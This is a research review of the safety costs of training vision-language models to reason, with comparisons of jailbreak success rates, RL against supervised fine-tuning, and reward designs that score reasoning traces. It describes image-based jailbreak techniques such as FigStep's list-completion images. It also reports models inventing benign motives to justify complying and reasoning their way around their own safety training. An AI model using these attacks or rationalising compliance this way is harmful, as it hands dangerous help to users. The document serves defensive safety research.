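Models trained to reason about images often comply with more harmful requests than the models they were trained from. Outcome rewards may not be the cause, because developers often combine reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on long examples of reasoning, and either could make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. Most published comparisons test finished models, which makes the effects of the two hard to separate.

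### The reasoning tax

*SafeMLRM* (Fang, Wang et al., 2025) coined the term "reasoning tax" for this loss of safety. The researchers sent harmful requests on ten topics, such as fraud, hate speech and illegal activity, to five open reasoning models and the four ordinary models they were built from. A judge model rated the harm in each response from 0 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counted as a successful attack. On average, attacks succeeded 59.52% of the time on the reasoning models and 28.22% on the originals, a gap of 31.30 points. Some of that gap comes from harmful text in the reasoning traces, which the originals didn't write, but the gap was still 25.89 points when the researchers rated only the final answers.

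The paper's abstract puts the gap at 37.44%, but its results give 31.30 points, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The abstract also reports a 25-fold rise in attack success in certain scenarios, but that figure comes from one pair of models on one topic. Qwen2.5-VL complied with fewer than 3% of requests about illegal activity, while R1-Onevision, a reasoning model built on it, complied with more than 50%. Across all the models, the average rate on that topic rose 3.79-fold.

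The researchers presented each request both as plain text and as a jailbreak, an attempt to get around a model's safety training, in which an image carried the harmful wording. Safety declined mostly on plain requests. On MM-SafetyBench, the reasoning models' harm ratings averaged about 1.5 points higher than the originals' on plain requests, but only 0.4 points higher on jailbreaks. The originals already complied with most jailbreaks, so their harm ratings had less room to rise. The headline rates also appear to describe plain requests, because the average harm rating reported with them is 1.43 for the originals, which averaged about 3.5 on jailbreaks.

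The researchers suggest that one reasoning model, Mulberry-Llama, could be a blueprint for safer designs, but it became safer only on plain requests. Its attack success rate on those fell by 4.8 points, while its average harm rating on MM-SafetyBench's jailbreaks rose from 2.5 to 3.4, the largest increase of the five models.

### Seven models before and after

*Think in Safety* (May 2025) reports tests of 11 reasoning models and the original versions of seven of them. The researchers used three sets of jailbreaks. FigStep has 500 harmful requests, each shown as an image of an empty numbered list that the model is asked to fill in. MM-SafetyBench combines generated pictures with harmful words, and JailBreaKV tests whether attacks designed for text-only models also work on models that take images.

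The table shows the change in attack success rate, in points, from the original model to the reasoning model. A positive number means the reasoning model is less safe. The last column instead shows the change in safety score on SIUO, the test of combined hazards, where a positive number means the reasoning model is safer.

| Reasoning model | Original | FigStep | MM-SafetyBench | JailBreaKV | SIUO |
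|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-CoT | Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | +29.00 | +33.81 | +27.86 | −10.18 |
| Mulberry-Llama | Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | +11.60 | +26.25 | +7.50 | +0.59 |
| R1-Onevision | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | +5.00 | +13.08 | +19.64 | −12.63 |
| Kimi-VL-Thinking | Kimi-VL | +6.60 | +13.75 | +11.43 | +10.93 |
| LlamaV-o1 | Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | +3.60 | +15.48 | +7.86 | −3.20 |
| LMM-R1 | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | +3.53 | +1.97 | +6.07 | −2.99 |
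| MM-Eureka | InternVL-2.5-8B | +0.80 | +0.48 | −3.21 | 0.00 |

The average rise on jailbreaks was 11.53 points, but LLaVA-CoT accounts for more than a third of the total. Without it, the average would be 8.4 points, so the training still makes models less safe on average, though how much depends heavily on the model.

Reasoning sometimes helped models recognize hazards that arise only when an image and text are combined. On SIUO, Kimi-VL-Thinking scored 35.9%, up from 25.0% for the original model, a gain of about 18 of the 167 cases. In one example, the original model answered without identifying the risk, while the reasoning model worked out what could go wrong. Across the seven models, however, the average score fell by 2.5 points.

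On MSSBench, the other test of combined hazards, no model's score changed by more than 2 points. This is weak evidence that the models stayed as safe as before. Half of the test's scenarios are safe and half are dangerous, so a model that treats everything as safe scores 50%. The seven reasoning models and their originals all scored between 49% and 54%. In the scenarios where the model directs a physical agent, LLaVA-CoT handled every safe case correctly and missed every dangerous one.

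The researchers also replaced the images with written descriptions to see how much the pictures contributed. R1-Onevision's compliance with MM-SafetyBench requests fell from 80% to 65%, while the original model's fell from 66% to 48%. The gap between them grew from 13 to 17 points, so R1-Onevision's extra compliance didn't depend on receiving the pictures.

The result was very different for LLaVA-CoT. When descriptions replaced the images, Llama 3.2 Vision, the model it was trained from, complied with 59% of requests instead of 38%, while LLaVA-CoT complied with 60%. The gap between them shrank from 34 points to 1. Llama 3.2 Vision seems to be more cautious when an image is present, and LLaVA-CoT seems to have lost that extra caution. However, a description can leave out or soften the harmful wording, so the test may change the content of a request as well as its form.

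Among newer models, those that reason are not generally less safe. *DeepSight* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested a group that included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. On benchmarks with images, reasoning models had an average safety score of 0.563, compared with 0.538 for the others. On text, the two groups scored about the same. The researchers credit reasoning with helping models detect requests split between text and image.

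These averages compare different models from different developers, though, not the same model before and after training. The best and worst groups of models were 0.33 apart, so a gap of 0.025 could easily come from which models happened to be in each category. The result shows that reasoning models can be at least as safe as ordinary ones, but learning to reason may still have made them less safe, because a developer can repair that damage with later safety training.

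### Is reinforcement learning to blame?

Jailbreak success rose least for MM-Eureka and LMM-R1, which learned to reason through rule-based reinforcement learning, as the titles of their papers state. It rose most for LLaVA-CoT, which learned through supervised fine-tuning alone. Averaged over the three sets of jailbreaks, attack success rose by 1.6 points for the first two models and by 15.5 points for the other five, whose training varied. If correctness rewards were the main cause of the loss of safety, we would expect larger rises in the first two models than in the others.

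The starting models also differed in safety. Llama 3.2 Vision was the safest of them on all three sets of jailbreaks, so LLaVA-CoT, which was built on it, had more safety to lose. InternVL-2.5, the starting model for MM-Eureka, already complied with 71% of the FigStep requests. But starting safety can't be the whole explanation. InternVL-2.5 complied with only 15% of the JailBreaKV requests, which left plenty of room for a rise, yet MM-Eureka complied with slightly fewer (a difference of 3.21 points, or nine of the 280 requests). The three models built on Llama 3.2 Vision also had average rises of 9, 15 and 30 points, so the training clearly matters too.

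However, Fang and colleagues tested a different version of MM-Eureka, built on Qwen2.5-VL instead of InternVL, and found that rule-based reinforcement learning had apparently made it much less safe. On plain-text requests about illegal activity, its average harm rating was 2.23 out of 5, compared with 0.04 for the base model. Across all ten topics in MM-SafetyBench, the rating rose from 1.52 to 3.21.

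These findings conflict less than they seem to. The Qwen version's harm rating rose only from 3.60 to 3.86 on MM-SafetyBench's jailbreaks, and from 3.56 to 3.59 on a second set made with the same method as FigStep. The small changes for the InternVL version also come from jailbreaks, because *Think in Safety* didn't include plain requests in its attack tests. Both versions may have become less cautious mainly about openly harmful requests, which the original models were most likely to refuse, and a benchmark made up entirely of jailbreaks would largely miss that change.

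The prompts may also explain part of the rise from 0.04 to 2.23. Fang and colleagues gave the reasoning models a template that told them to think before answering, while the original models simply answered. Asking a model to reason can itself change how it treats a harmful request. When Cho and colleagues removed "Let's think step by step" from a text-only model's prompt, its harmfulness scores changed. Fang and colleagues would have needed to give the original models the same template to separate the effect of the prompt from that of the training.

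### What text-only experiments show

To check their theory, Cho and colleagues tested text-only Qwen models on 1,418 harmful requests from five datasets, using the same prompt before and after training. A classifier judged whether each response was harmful. On average, the share of harmful responses fell by 3.2 percentage points after RLVR and rose by 24.75 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning.

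These averages hide a lot of variation. The table combines the paper's results for the five datasets into one rate for each model.

| Starting model | Training | Harmful before | Harmful after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR (REINFORCE++) | 59.8% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR (GRPO) | 59.8% | 51.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RLVR (GRPO) | 26.0% | 28.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR (GRPO) | 14.5% | 16.9% |
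| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR (GRPO, on code) | 14.5% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RLVR (GRPO) | 9.8% | 13.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised (OpenThinker) | 9.8% | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised (s1.1) | 9.8% | 44.1% |

The overall decline in harmful responses after RLVR comes entirely from two runs that started with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model that gave harmful responses to 60% of the requests. In the other four runs, the rate of harmful responses rose by an average of 2.4 percentage points. For the 32-billion-parameter model, nearly all of the rise was on the largest dataset, BeaverTails, where the rate went from 9.9% to 15.7%. With 1,000 requests, that change is probably too large to be chance.

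The researchers tested statistically whether harmfulness had risen across all the runs combined, so large falls in two runs could cancel smaller rises in four. The instruction-tuned models are the most relevant because they had already been trained to refuse harmful requests, and further training could weaken that caution. RLVR made these models slightly less safe.

Even so, a rise of 4 points is small beside the rises of 15 and 34 points after supervised fine-tuning of the same 32-billion-parameter model. But the comparison is uneven, because other groups trained the two supervised models on different data, and those models learned much more. They solved 53% and 60% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, up from 13% before training. After RLVR, the model solved 17%, and its scores on two easier mathematics tests rose by less than a point. RLVR may have hardly changed the model's safety for the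 same reason it hardly changed its mathematics.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, made a fairer comparison of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, with each pair of runs starting from the same model and targeting the same task. They trained text-only Llama and Qwen models on instruction following, general knowledge or an arithmetic game called Countdown, then measured how much performance the models lost on other tasks. The supervised runs used correct responses written by a larger model, while the reinforcement learning runs used GRPO with a correctness reward.

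The difference could be large, as it was for the 8-billion-parameter Llama. Supervised fine-tuning on Countdown raised its score on that task by 25.5 points but lowered its average on the other tasks by 36.4 points. Reinforcement learning with GRPO raised the Countdown score by 60.4 points, and the average on the other tasks rose by 0.5 points. The model trained with reinforcement learning learned more and forgot less, so how much a model learns can't fully explain how much it forgets.

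Removing the KL penalty hardly changed forgetting, except when the researchers trained Llama models on instruction following, so the penalty doesn't seem to be the main reason for this stability. Forgetting also stayed low when they replaced GRPO with REINFORCE, an older algorithm that doesn't compare each response with the others in its group.

Forgetting depended most on whether the model trained on responses it had recently written itself. Reinforcement learning does this by design. Supervised fine-tuning on correct responses caused a lot of forgetting when the model had written them all before training, but little or none when it wrote new ones before each pass through the data. This suggests why imitating another model's long reasoning could be so damaging to safety. The text is unlike anything the model would write, so learning to produce it may disrupt behavior unrelated to the task.

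This is indirect evidence about safety. The other tasks included two sets of safety tests, but the main results combine them with mathematics and the remaining tasks, so a gain in mathematics could hide a small loss of safety.

*Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) compares supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning under controlled conditions for models that reason about images, but its main results concern accuracy. Supervised fine-tuning worked better for weaker models, and in some GRPO runs the training reward kept rising while accuracy on mathematics tests fell. A similar comparison that also tested the trained models on plain harmful requests and jailbreaks would show much more directly whether a correctness reward makes these models less safe.

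### Unsafe answers after safe reasoning

If training damages safety through the reasoning, unsafe answers should usually follow unsafe reasoning traces. When Fang and colleagues sent 1,000 jailbreak requests to three of their models, 93.7% of the unsafe answers followed unsafe traces, and 90.9% of the unsafe traces were followed by unsafe answers.

Some models gave safe answers after unsafe reasoning, but this was uncommon. The exact rate is unclear because the paper gives the share of unsafe traces that led to safe answers as 12.4%, 16.23% and 16.9% in different places, while the 90.9% figure implies 9.1%.

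*Think in Safety* found a much looser connection on FigStep. These are the results for R1-Onevision, as shares of all its responses:

| | Safe answer | Unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|
| Safe trace | 13.6% | 29.4% |
| Unsafe trace | 14.2% | 42.8% |

On FigStep, the model gave unsafe answers to 72.2% of the requests. About 41% of those unsafe answers (29.4% of all requests) followed safe traces. On MM-SafetyBench, only about 2.4% of the same model's unsafe answers followed safe traces, which is close to Fang and colleagues' result. For four other models, the share was 36% to 66% on FigStep and 4% to 10% on MM-SafetyBench, so the type of request seems to matter more than the model.

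FigStep asks the model to complete a list, which may explain the difference. A model can use its trace to plan three items of about equal length and write the harmful details only in the answer. The researchers describe cases like this, in which the model produces harmful content without first thinking deeply about it. A judge that looks for harmful content would pass such a trace, but the reasoning isn't safe, because the model never considered the danger or whether it should help.

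A model may also recognize the danger and then fail to act on it. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal state, to estimate how strongly reasoning models were inclined to refuse at each point in their responses. In many poorly aligned models, the inclination stayed high throughout the reasoning and dropped sharply just before the answer began. The researchers traced part of the drop to a few attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens the model uses. If this also happens in models that take images, a judge might be unable to reliably predict the answer from a cautious reasoning trace.

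Models can also recognize that a request is harmful and then find a reason to comply. In several examples from *Think in Safety*, the model assumes that the user wants the information for education, entertainment or a hypothetical scenario, though nothing in the request suggests this, and provides it. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) describes language models reasoning their way around their safety training in the same way after training on harmless reasoning tasks, so the behavior can appear without images and without training examples that reward harmful help.

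Rewarding safe answers doesn't necessarily remove unsafe reasoning. *SAVeR²* (2026) reports that safety training with PPO and GRPO made final outputs safe but consistently failed to make the reasoning traces safe. Zhou and colleagues' findings were less negative, since their safety-verdict reward did improve the reasoning.

### Is the caution lost or only harder to reach?

*Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) blames reduced safety on reinforcement learning that puts accuracy ahead of safety. In its most striking comparison, on a set of image-based jailbreaks called Hades, the attack success rate was 19.13% for Qwen2.5-VL and 69.07% for R1-Onevision.

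Their way of counting makes these rates look high. They drew three responses to each request and counted the attack as successful if any response had harmful content in its trace or answer. If the three responses were independent, a model that gave a harmful response 32% of the time would have a success rate of 1 − 0.68³, or about 69%. The original model's 19% would correspond to giving a harmful response about 7% of the time. Responses to the same request tend to resemble one another, so the true rates for single responses probably lie between these figures and the published ones. R1-Onevision would be much less safe than the original model either way.

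The comparison doesn't establish the cause, because the researchers didn't train matched models with and without reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also can't explain the problems of LLaVA-CoT, one of the six reasoning models they studied.

The researchers also tested whether the lost caution could be recovered. They had three models propose up to 20 versions of the next reasoning step on Hades requests and kept the safest one. Even the best of 20 usually fell short of their safety threshold. When they inserted "Wait, think safely" before the model continued, two proposals were enough to reach the threshold. "Wait, think again", which doesn't mention safety, didn't work. The models could evidently still reason safely but had become very unlikely to start doing so.

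The researchers turned this into a defence. A safety model monitors the reasoning trace and inserts the phrase only when a step looks unsafe. On Hades, R1-Onevision's attack success rate fell from 69.07% to 5.65%. Its accuracy on MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning with images, went from 65.2% to 65.0%. Intervening in the first one to three steps was usually enough, which suggests that the early steps determine whether a model will help and the later steps elaborate on that. The researchers chose the phrase using samples from the same four benchmarks they used to test the defence, so it may work less well on unfamiliar attacks.

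The defence also cut LLaVA-CoT's attack success rate on MM-SafetyBench by 50.2 points. LLaVA-CoT never went through reinforcement learning, yet its safe reasoning had become rare but remained recoverable, so we can't infer from this pattern which kind of training caused the damage.

In *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models*, Kim and colleagues (2026) instead attribute harmful responses to the structure of the reasoning that models learn. They report that supervised fine-tuning on just 1,000 examples with a different structure strongly improved safety. Supervised fine-tuning can therefore also repair the kind of severe damage it does in Cho and colleagues' comparison.

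*Think in Safety* supports the same conclusion for models that take images. The study fine-tuned R1-Onevision on 4,394 examples, most of which contained reasoning about unsafe requests written with the help of safety guidelines. Attack success on FigStep fell from 72.2% to 15.8%, and the safety score on SIUO rose from 17.3% to 71.3%. Training on the same answers without the reasoning reduced attack success nearly as much on FigStep (to 20.8%) and more on MM-SafetyBench (to 16.4%, compared with 21.8% with the reasoning). But the model then tended to give short refusals with no explanation.

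Supervised fine-tuning doesn't reliably fix the problem, however. *Beyond SFT* (2025) found that its effect on safety varied widely with the dataset and the model, and that it often made text-only models worse at reasoning. The researchers recommend reinforcement learning instead, with a reward that includes safety.

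## Rewards that also score the reasoning

A safety reward that scores the reasoning trace as well as the final answer should discourage unsafe reasoning that an answer-only reward would miss, provided the grader can recognize it. Several groups have used such rewards to train models that reason about images, and they report large gains in safety. Any safety reward might have produced much of those gains, though. The most useful comparison is with otherwise identical training that scores only the answer, but few groups made it.

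### How SaFeR-VLM works

Yi and colleagues started by looking for questions that models answer inconsistently. They pooled about 159,000 questions about images from three public datasets and had seven models answer each one three times. A judge model scored the reasoning and the answer in each response from 1 to 10. The average of these scores measured quality, and their spread gave an instability score:

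instability = 0.4 × (spread within each model) + 0.6 × (spread between models)

Spread here is the standard deviation, with answer scores weighted 60% and reasoning scores 40%. The researchers kept 10,000 questions of moderate quality and high instability.

A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a group of responses with equal rewards, so questions that draw varied responses should teach it more. After training on the chosen questions, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 62.7% for safety on SIUO, the test of combined hazards. It scored 45.2% after training on questions from the region below the chosen one, and 41.8% with questions from the region above.

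During training, the model writes five responses to each question. A judge model with 7 billion parameters receives the image, the question and the whole response, including the reasoning trace. A response passes the safety check if the judge calls it safe and scores its reasoning above 3 out of 10. If a response fails, the model has to explain what was unsafe about it. The model then writes a new response with the failed one and the explanation in its context, and the judge scores that response.

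GRPO trains on the explanation and the new response instead of the failed one, so it never directly makes the failed response less likely. A poor correction scores badly, but a good one can get as high a reward as a response that was safe on the first attempt. This trains the model to recover from unsafe responses, and its first attempts become safer only if that training carries over to them.

The judge computes each score as a weighted average:

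| Score | Criteria and weights |
|---|---|
| Reasoning | Safety awareness 40%, logical coherence 25%, use of evidence and the image 25%, handling of uncertainty and errors 10% |
| Answer | Correctness 30%, usefulness 30%, completeness 25%, safety 15% |

Some rules override the averages. Both scores drop to 1 if the response gives high-risk guidance without specific precautions, and a phrase like "be careful" is not specific enough. Vague or missing references to the image lower each score by 2 to 4 points. Invented facts cap both scores at 4. A contradiction between the trace and the answer caps the reasoning score at 3 and the answer score at 4.

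The method rescales the two scores to run from 0 to 1 and adds them together, along with a weighted score for correct formatting.

### Scoring one response

Take the earlier example of a bottle with "water" written on tape above a printed corrosive-hazard symbol. The user asks how much to drink after a run. Suppose the trace notes that the handwriting and the symbol conflict, and the answer tells the user not to drink any of the liquid. The judge might score it like this:

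reasoning: 0.40 × 9 + 0.25 × 8 + 0.25 × 8 + 0.10 × 6 = 8.2, which rounds to 8

answer: 0.30 × 8 + 0.30 × 7 + 0.25 × 6 + 0.15 × 9 = 7.35, which rounds to 7

If rescaling turns 1 into 0 and 10 into 1, the total is 7/9 + 6/9, or 1.44, before the formatting score.

Now suppose the trace also includes the false claim that the label identifies the liquid as sulphuric acid. A grader that read only the answer would miss this error, because the advice is still right. When the reasoning is scored too, the cap for invented facts lowers both scores to 4, and the total falls to 3/9 + 3/9, or 0.67. The one false detail reduces the reward by more than half.

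This response still passes the safety check because its reasoning score is above 3. A response always fails the check if its answer contradicts its reasoning. If the trace concluded that the bottle held water and the answer then warned against drinking it, the model would have to explain and correct the response, even though the user would have been safe.

A response that recommended half a litre should get 1 for both scores, since the rules list ingestion as high-risk. But this depends on whether the judge takes the symbol into account. If it relied on the handwriting instead, it would reward the unsafe response for sound reasoning. Yao and colleagues' results suggest that an unreliable check of visual evidence can do more harm than good.

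### What each score added

Yi and colleagues tested the parts of their method on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL. The table gives average safety and helpfulness over six benchmarks, and lists safety separately for the two tests of combined hazards.

| Training | Safety | Helpfulness | MSSBench safety | SIUO safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.81 | 48.25 | 8.42 | 11.68 |
| Answer reward | 58.56 | 71.21 | 23.67 | 32.63 |
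| Reasoning reward | 57.66 | 71.40 | 24.54 | 32.63 |
| Both | 63.83 | 75.16 | 42.45 | 36.23 |
| Both, with reflection | 70.15 | 78.97 | 47.40 | 41.92 |

The answer reward alone produced 22.75 of the 34.34 points gained in safety, or about two thirds. The reasoning reward added another 5.27 points, and reflection added 6.32. These shares depend on the order in which the components were added, because the reasoning reward by itself produced nearly as large a gain as the answer reward. The two rewards evidently overlap a great deal, which isn't surprising, since one judge produces both after reading the same response.

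More than half of the improvement from combining the answer and reasoning rewards came from MSSBench. On SIUO, adding the reasoning reward to the answer reward raised safety by 3.6 points, or about six of the 167 cases, while helpfulness fell from 52.69 to 47.60. Scoring the reasoning may well help most with combined hazards, but the size of the gain differs between the two tests.

The effect on users could be smaller than 5.27 points. The safety measure averages a score for the reasoning and a score for the answer, so the reasoning score could have risen by 10.54 points while the answer score stayed the same. Combining the rewards could also help just by averaging out some of the judge's errors.

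The ablation may also understate the value of reading the trace. The paper describes one fixed grading prompt for all its experiments, and that prompt caps the answer score at 4 if the trace contradicts the answer or contains invented facts. The version trained on the answer reward was therefore probably learning from its trace to some extent, and a reward that ignored the trace completely might have done worse.

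The grading criteria and the judge model mattered as much as the choice of reward. The weighted criteria gave a safety score of 78.81 on BeaverTails-V, compared with 39.07 for a simpler grading prompt. Replacing the 7-billion-parameter judge, which had been trained for grading, with a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model lowered safety on VLGuard from 82.03 to 76.70.

At 7 billion parameters, the full method raised average safety from 49.26 to 81.91, above GPT-5-mini's 75.44, and helpfulness from 73.29 to 84.45. GPT-4o-mini graded these tests. Training used a different judge, which helps rule out gains from learning one judge's quirks, but the scores could still reflect preferences that both judges share. The test gives full marks for safety to only one style of refusal, so the model may have gained partly by learning that style.

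### Checking labels by rule

Rong and colleagues avoid using a judge model during training. Their method, SafeGRPO, makes the model describe the image in its trace and then write three labels, which state whether the image is safe, whether the text is safe and whether the combination is safe. A program compares these with reference labels:

label score = 0 if the combined label is wrong; otherwise 0.5, plus 0.25 for a correct image label and 0.25 for a correct text label

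reward = 0.5 × label score + 0.5 × behaviour score

The behaviour score is 1 if the combined label is correct and the model then acts on it, by refusing an unsafe request or answering a safe one. Otherwise it is 0. A response in the wrong format earns nothing.

In the earlier example of the tent and the charcoal grill, the image and the text are safe separately but unsafe together. The rewards would be:

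| Labels in the trace | Final response | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | Refuses | 1 |
| Combination unsafe, but image wrongly labelled unsafe | Refuses | 0.875 |
| All correct | Gives the tips | 0.5 |
| Combination wrongly labelled safe | Refuses | 0 |
| Combination wrongly labelled safe | Gives the tips | 0 |

A refusal that doesn't follow from the trace gets no reward, which is clearly better than searching the answer for "I cannot". But the program checks only the labels, not the reasons for them. A model that hallucinates a weapon in the tent could label the image unsafe, refuse for that reason, and still get a reward of 0.875.

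The program also detects refusals by searching for keywords, including "unsafe". A helpful answer about lighting a grill in a garden could therefore count as a refusal and lose half its reward if it mentioned unsafe places to put the grill.

GPT-5 wrote the reference labels for about 3,000 image-request pairs. It rated the safety of each part from 0 to 10, and the researchers discarded any pair with a rating between 3 and 7 or with low confidence. Volunteers checked a sample and largely agreed with the labels. Clear cases make the rewards reliable, but selecting them removes the borderline requests on which a model most needs judgement. This selection is nearly the opposite of Yi and colleagues' search for unstable questions.

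SafeGRPO raised Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking's average safety score against jailbreaks from 89.28 to 99.02 and its SIUO score from 86.52 to 94.31. These SIUO scores are much higher than SaFeR-VLM's because they come from ratings on a sliding scale, whereas Yi and colleagues counted only responses with full marks.

Rong and colleagues also trained one version on the label score alone and another on the behaviour score alone, and both were less safe than the full method. Even the behaviour score requires a correct combined label in the trace, so neither version used an answer-only reward. It is therefore unknown how much of SafeGRPO's gain comes from the labels.

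### Finding the step that goes wrong

A single score for a long trace doesn't show which sentence caused the problem. *When Safe Unimodal Inputs Collide* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with Safety-aware Reasoning Path Optimization (SRPO), which trains on comparisons between possible next steps instead of using reinforcement learning.

The researchers first built a dataset of 4,779 image-request pairs called SSUI ("Safe-Semantics-but-Unsafe-Interpretation"). In each pair, the image and the request are harmless separately but dangerous together. A group of AI agents started with about 25,000 ordinary photos, wrote requests and step-by-step explanations of the danger, checked them and discarded unsuitable ones. People then revised the results.

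For each example, SRPO follows a reasoning path towards the safe reference answer. At every step, it samples continuations until it has one that reaches that answer and one that doesn't. In the photo of bleach and an acidic toilet cleaner, both continuations might start from a correct description of the two products, but one then mentions chlorine gas while the other calculates how much of each product to pour. Since everything before that point is identical, comparing them isolates the step that led to the unsafe answer.

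Apart from a scaling factor, the loss for each pair is:

−log(probability of the good continuation ÷ combined probability of both)

The loss is 0.69 when the two are equally likely and 0.10 when the good one is ten times as likely, so training concentrates on steps where the model still tends to go wrong. SRPO adds 0.3 times the total of these losses to an ordinary loss for imitating the reference path.

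The labels "good" and "bad" depend only on a continuation's final answer, so one that misreads the bottles but still reaches the reference answer counts as good. SRPO can locate a mistake more precisely than a single score for the whole response can, but it still misses some of the errors that final-answer checking misses, because it never checks whether a step is true.

SRPO raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on MSSBench from 55.36% to 73.89%, and its safety rate on VLSBench, another test of combined hazards, from 20.45% to 67.43%. It also beat three alternatives that used the same dataset: supervised fine-tuning on the reference answers alone, and DPO and ORPO, which learn from preferences between complete responses. These results are reasonable evidence that comparing individual steps helps, but none of the alternatives was reinforcement learning with an answer-only safety reward.

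### Rewarding a clarifying question

SAFE-PRO, the system from Cai and colleagues that asks about ambiguous requests, combines SRPO's step comparisons with GRPO. Its reward is:

1.0 × safety + 0.2 × helpfulness − 0.3 × needless refusal + 0.05 × efficiency

A judge model scores safety as 0 or 1 from the final answer alone. The reasoning affects training mainly through the step comparisons, which are separate from the reward.

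Each question the model asks lowers the efficiency score by 0.5, which lowers the total reward by 0.025 points. If helpfulness stays the same, asking increases the expected reward whenever it raises the chance of a safe final answer by more than 2.5 percentage points. Earlier systems for interactive models penalized extra questions more heavily. The researchers found that these heavier penalties discouraged their model from asking when there was a real risk.

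Their ablation comes closer than most to isolating the value of training on the reasoning. The test used 391 ambiguous requests, with a model playing the user, and measured how often conversations ended unsafely when the user had a dangerous plan.

| Version | Unsafe endings | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Full SAFE-PRO | 15.8% | 19.7% |
| Without step comparisons | 24.7% | 28.4% |
| Without clarifying questions | 38.5% | 35.2% |

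Without the step comparisons, the model is trained mostly on the safety of its final answers, although the helpfulness score still covers the whole exchange, including the reasoning. Restoring the comparisons prevented about 35 unsafe endings in the 391 conversations and also reduced needless refusals.

Asking questions made an even larger difference. Questions were especially useful in this test because the researchers created each request by deleting the detail that would have made the user's intention clear. The step comparisons may matter more on requests that include all the necessary detail.

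### Combining several graders

In *CoSMo-RL*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL in two stages of reinforcement learning. The first stage built general ability, and the second trained ability, safety and values together, because safety learned early can fade during later training on difficult tasks. The reward adds a score from a task-specific grader to scores for format, helpfulness and whether the response mentions important things in the image. On knowledge questions, the grader's score depends on the response's confidence as well as its correctness, so lucky guesses score lower.

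The trained model's safety rate rose from 38.2% to 79.6% on SIUO and from 70.4% to 90.9% on MM-SafetyBench. On MSSBench, the researchers also tested versions without the image or helpfulness scores:

| Reward | Safe situations handled correctly | Dangerous situations handled correctly | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 86.5% | 55.3% | 70.9% |
| Without image score | 89.2% | 38.5% | 63.8% |
| Without helpfulness score | 94.2% | 44.0% | 69.1% |
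| Without either | 69.8% | 71.0% | 70.4% |

Removing both scores hardly changed the average but made the model much more cautious, so they seem to have affected how readily the model refused more than how well it told safe situations from dangerous ones. The paper's discussion presents the image score as a remedy for excessive caution, but in its results the model without that score was less cautious. The researchers didn't train a version on answer safety alone.

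*SaFeR-ToolKit* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) goes further in prescribing what the trace should contain. The model must choose from named reasoning operations to examine the image, then assess the risk, and finally decide on a response. A judge scores the quality of these steps, but 20% of the reward depends on their number and variety. For that portion, a trace with fewer than three steps gets nothing, three different steps get 71% of the maximum, and six get all of it. Training can therefore favour extra steps that a simple question doesn't need, although the limit of six and a penalty for repetition reduce this incentive. The full training, which also included supervised fine-tuning and preference training, raised a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL's safety score from 29.39 to 84.40 and its helpfulness score from 45.04 to 71.13.

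*SAVeR²* gives text-only models four separate scores for whether the trace assesses the danger, whether the response contains anything harmful, whether the trace and answer agree, and whether the answer is useful. Before training, a second model writes guidance for each request, such as a list of harmful details to look for. A judge with this guidance has less to work out. The same approach might help with images if the guidance named the symbol on the bottle.

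### Needless refusals and ordinary ability

A model can become safer by refusing more requests, or lose other skills during safety training. The groups tested for these side effects unevenly. MOSSBench measures how often a model refuses harmless requests with images that look risky, and XSTest does much the same for text.

| Method and model | Needless refusals | Ordinary ability |
|---|---|---|
| SaFeR-VLM | Not tested separately | Not tested |
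| SafeGRPO, Qwen3-VL-8B | 21.0% → 20.0% (MOSSBench) | 78.0 → 78.8 |
| SRPO, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 24.6% → 38.4% (MOSSBench) | Not tested |
| SAFE-PRO, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 24.6% → 19.7% (MOSSBench) | Not tested |
| CoSMo-RL, Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 8.8% → 0.8% (XSTest) | 61.2 → 68.9 |

Whether SRPO increased refusals of harmless requests depended on the test. The SRPO paper reports that they fell from 4.7% to 2.8% on another benchmark, USBBench. The rise on MOSSBench appeared only when the same group retested SRPO for the SAFE-PRO paper. Training on the reasoning doesn't by itself prevent excessive caution. SAFE-PRO needed its explicit penalty to do so, and without the penalty its refusal rate was 33.5%.

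CoSMo-RL's low rate on XSTest covers only text. With images, the model mishandled 13.5% of the safe situations in MSSBench. GPT-4o mishandled only 0.7% of them but did far worse on the dangerous ones. CoSMo-RL's average for ordinary ability also leaves out instruction following. Its score on IF-Eval, which tests whether a model obeys precise instructions about its output, fell from 86.3% to 74.9%. That 11.4-point drop is larger than the average gain on the reasoning tests, though Ding and colleagues say there was no significant drop.

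SafeGRPO has the most convincing results here because Rong and colleagues compared it with other training methods on both side effects. Supervised fine-tuning on the data from *Think in Safety* raised the same 8-billion-parameter model's refusals on MOSSBench from 21% to 64% and lowered its average ability score from 78.0 to 52.0. Part of that loss came from answers in the wrong format. SafeGRPO's advantage may come as much from reinforcement learning as from scoring the reasoning, since Chen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on correct answers also preserved other skills much better than supervised fine-tuning.

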